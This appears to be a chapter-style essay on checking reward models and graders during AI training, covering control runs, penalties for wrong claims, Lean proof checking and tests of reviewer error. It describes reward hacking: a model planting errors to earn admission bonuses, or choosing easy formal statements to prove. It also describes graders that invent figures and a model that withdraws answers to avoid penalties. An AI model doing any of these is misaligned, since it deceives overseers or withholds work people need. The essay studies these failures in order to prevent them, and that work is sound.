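The proposals that the predictor rated highest were run because training was about to encourage them. On the main group of test tasks, they produced over one and a half times the average real gain of proposals chosen at random. A developer who wants to repair a reward model should therefore start by checking the answers the model rates highest. She still needs a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong overall.

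In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used an expert for the same purpose on two tasks with no answer key: writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments. When the reward model was not retrained, training against it raised quality by the expert's standards at first, then lowered it within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton collected new expert feedback during training and used it to retrain the reward model. On the planning task, this matched the results of having the expert grade every answer, with a tenth as many expert reviews. Written feedback mattered, because on the story task a reward model that learned only from the expert's scores failed within 200 steps of each update.

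The "expert" in both tasks was a more capable AI model. The experiment shows how to keep a reward model consistent with what an expert approves, and if the expert can be misled, the updated reward model can be too.

### Controls for a training signal

Developers can apply several of these tests to the reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on maths problems using scores from a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge had no access to the right answers. Throughout training, the researchers logged whether each of the model's answers was correct, but did not use this log in the reward. They also trained one copy of the model on the answer key and another on random rewards.

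Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and to 76.9% with the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. The random control matters because earlier research found that models from this family sometimes improve even when the reward is meaningless. The log also revealed a gap on problems that the original model mostly failed, where the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being right but only 17% were.

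A grader also needs the evidence, such as the source passage, the data or the code. Without it, some graders make it up. In Alharbi's study, half of the reviews that models wrote from the text alone described figures the models had never received. But supplying the figures made the models give higher scores and find fewer errors, so a developer should test whether a grader uses the evidence it gets. The way evidence is presented also matters. Chen and colleagues found that labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described made AI reviewers reject far fewer correct recommendations.

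### Rewarding a model for backing down

If approval is the only reward, a model that can't support a claim does best by defending it. A developer who can check the answers could instead give 1 point for a correct claim, take away 3 for a wrong one and give 0 for a withdrawn one. Making a claim then raises the model's expected score only if the claim has more than a 75% chance of being right. With a penalty of *x* points, the chance must be greater than *x* / (1 + *x*).

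A correct narrow claim should score less than a correct broad one because it is less informative. Suppose "12% across the city" scores 1 point if right and has a 70% chance of being right, while "12% on these two routes" scores 0.4 and has a 95% chance. Either claim loses 3 points if wrong. The broad claim then averages −0.2 points and the narrow one 0.23, so the model should switch to the narrow claim. If new data raise the broad claim's chance to 90%, it averages 0.6, and the model should keep the broad claim.

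Each part of this scheme can backfire. A bonus for every admitted mistake would teach a model to admit trivial ones, and perhaps to leave rounding errors in its drafts to admit later. An admission should earn credit only if a checker confirms that the original claim was wrong, and it should earn more if the claim mattered more to the conclusion.

User reactions are a poor substitute for this check. In the public version of Nguyen and colleagues' system, users could mark a comment as resolved, and they did so for 24% of the comments they had liked and 41% of those they had disliked, probably because some people used the button to dismiss comments. A model trained on those clicks would learn partly from objections that users had rejected.

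The penalty can also make a model answer too few questions. If a model accurately estimates that it is right about 70% of the time on hard questions, a penalty of 3 should lead it to withdraw every answer to them. That would prevent mistakes on those questions but make the model useless for them. Developers should track the share of all questions the model answers correctly, as well as the share of its answers that are correct. They can lower the penalty where mistakes do little harm.

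### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people or AI models can write a proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. The confidence or elegance of the explanation doesn't affect the result. Apart from rare software bugs, the kernel never accepts an invalid proof, so a critic doesn't have to search a thousand steps for a bad one.

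Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement matches what the author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*, but mistakenly writes the formal version as "for every *n* there is a number *p* such that if *p* is larger than *n*, then *p* is prime." Choosing *p* = 0 proves this immediately, because 0 is never larger than *n*, so the condition is never met. Lean will accept the proof, although it doesn't show that there is a prime larger than *n*.

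Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. For non-negative whole numbers, it defines 3 − 5 as 0. A statement's assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. The reviewer should read every definition in the statement, try it on cases with known answers, and list the axioms the proof uses, since Lean lets authors add their own. A second mathematician can also help by translating the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original.

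Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but the statement is then the only place left for error or manipulation. If a model in training writes both, it can earn its reward by choosing a statement that is easy to prove, so the developer should choose the statement before the model starts on the proof.

This kind of check works for few claims outside mathematics and software. Lean could confirm that the analyst's 12% follows from her journey times, but not that roadworks had no effect on the buses that spring.

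### When nobody knows the answer

For many of the most important questions, a tester has no answer key, no better-informed reviewer and no outcome to check against for years. She can still find out how easily her reviewers accept wrong claims by asking an AI for help with two contradictory claims and showing the reviewers both results.

Suppose one analyst uses the AI tool to argue that bus lanes cut journey times by at least 10%, and another uses it to argue that the cut is smaller than that. Separate groups of reviewers see one report each, and 95% accept the first claim while 80% accept the second. One of the claims must be wrong, so at least 80% of the reviewers in one group accepted a wrong claim. If the acceptance rates without the tool were 80% and 20%, that minimum was only 20%. Repeating this over many questions would show whether the tool generally makes wrong claims easier to accept.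 The same method would work on the rival theories that AI wrote for a single finance result.

The test gives only a minimum for the reviewers' error rate. If 95% accept one report and 5% accept the other, the reviewers may be very good, or nearly all of them may be wrong. The tester can learn more by planting errors in similar work where she knows the answer, although reviewers who do well on easy cases may do worse on hard ones.

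Once reviewers have assessed a claim, adjusting the decision is better than demanding more confidence from them. A transport committee, for example, could avoid both rebuilding every main road and doing nothing by adding bus lanes to a few more routes, measuring similar roads without them over the same months, and writing down beforehand what result would make it stop.
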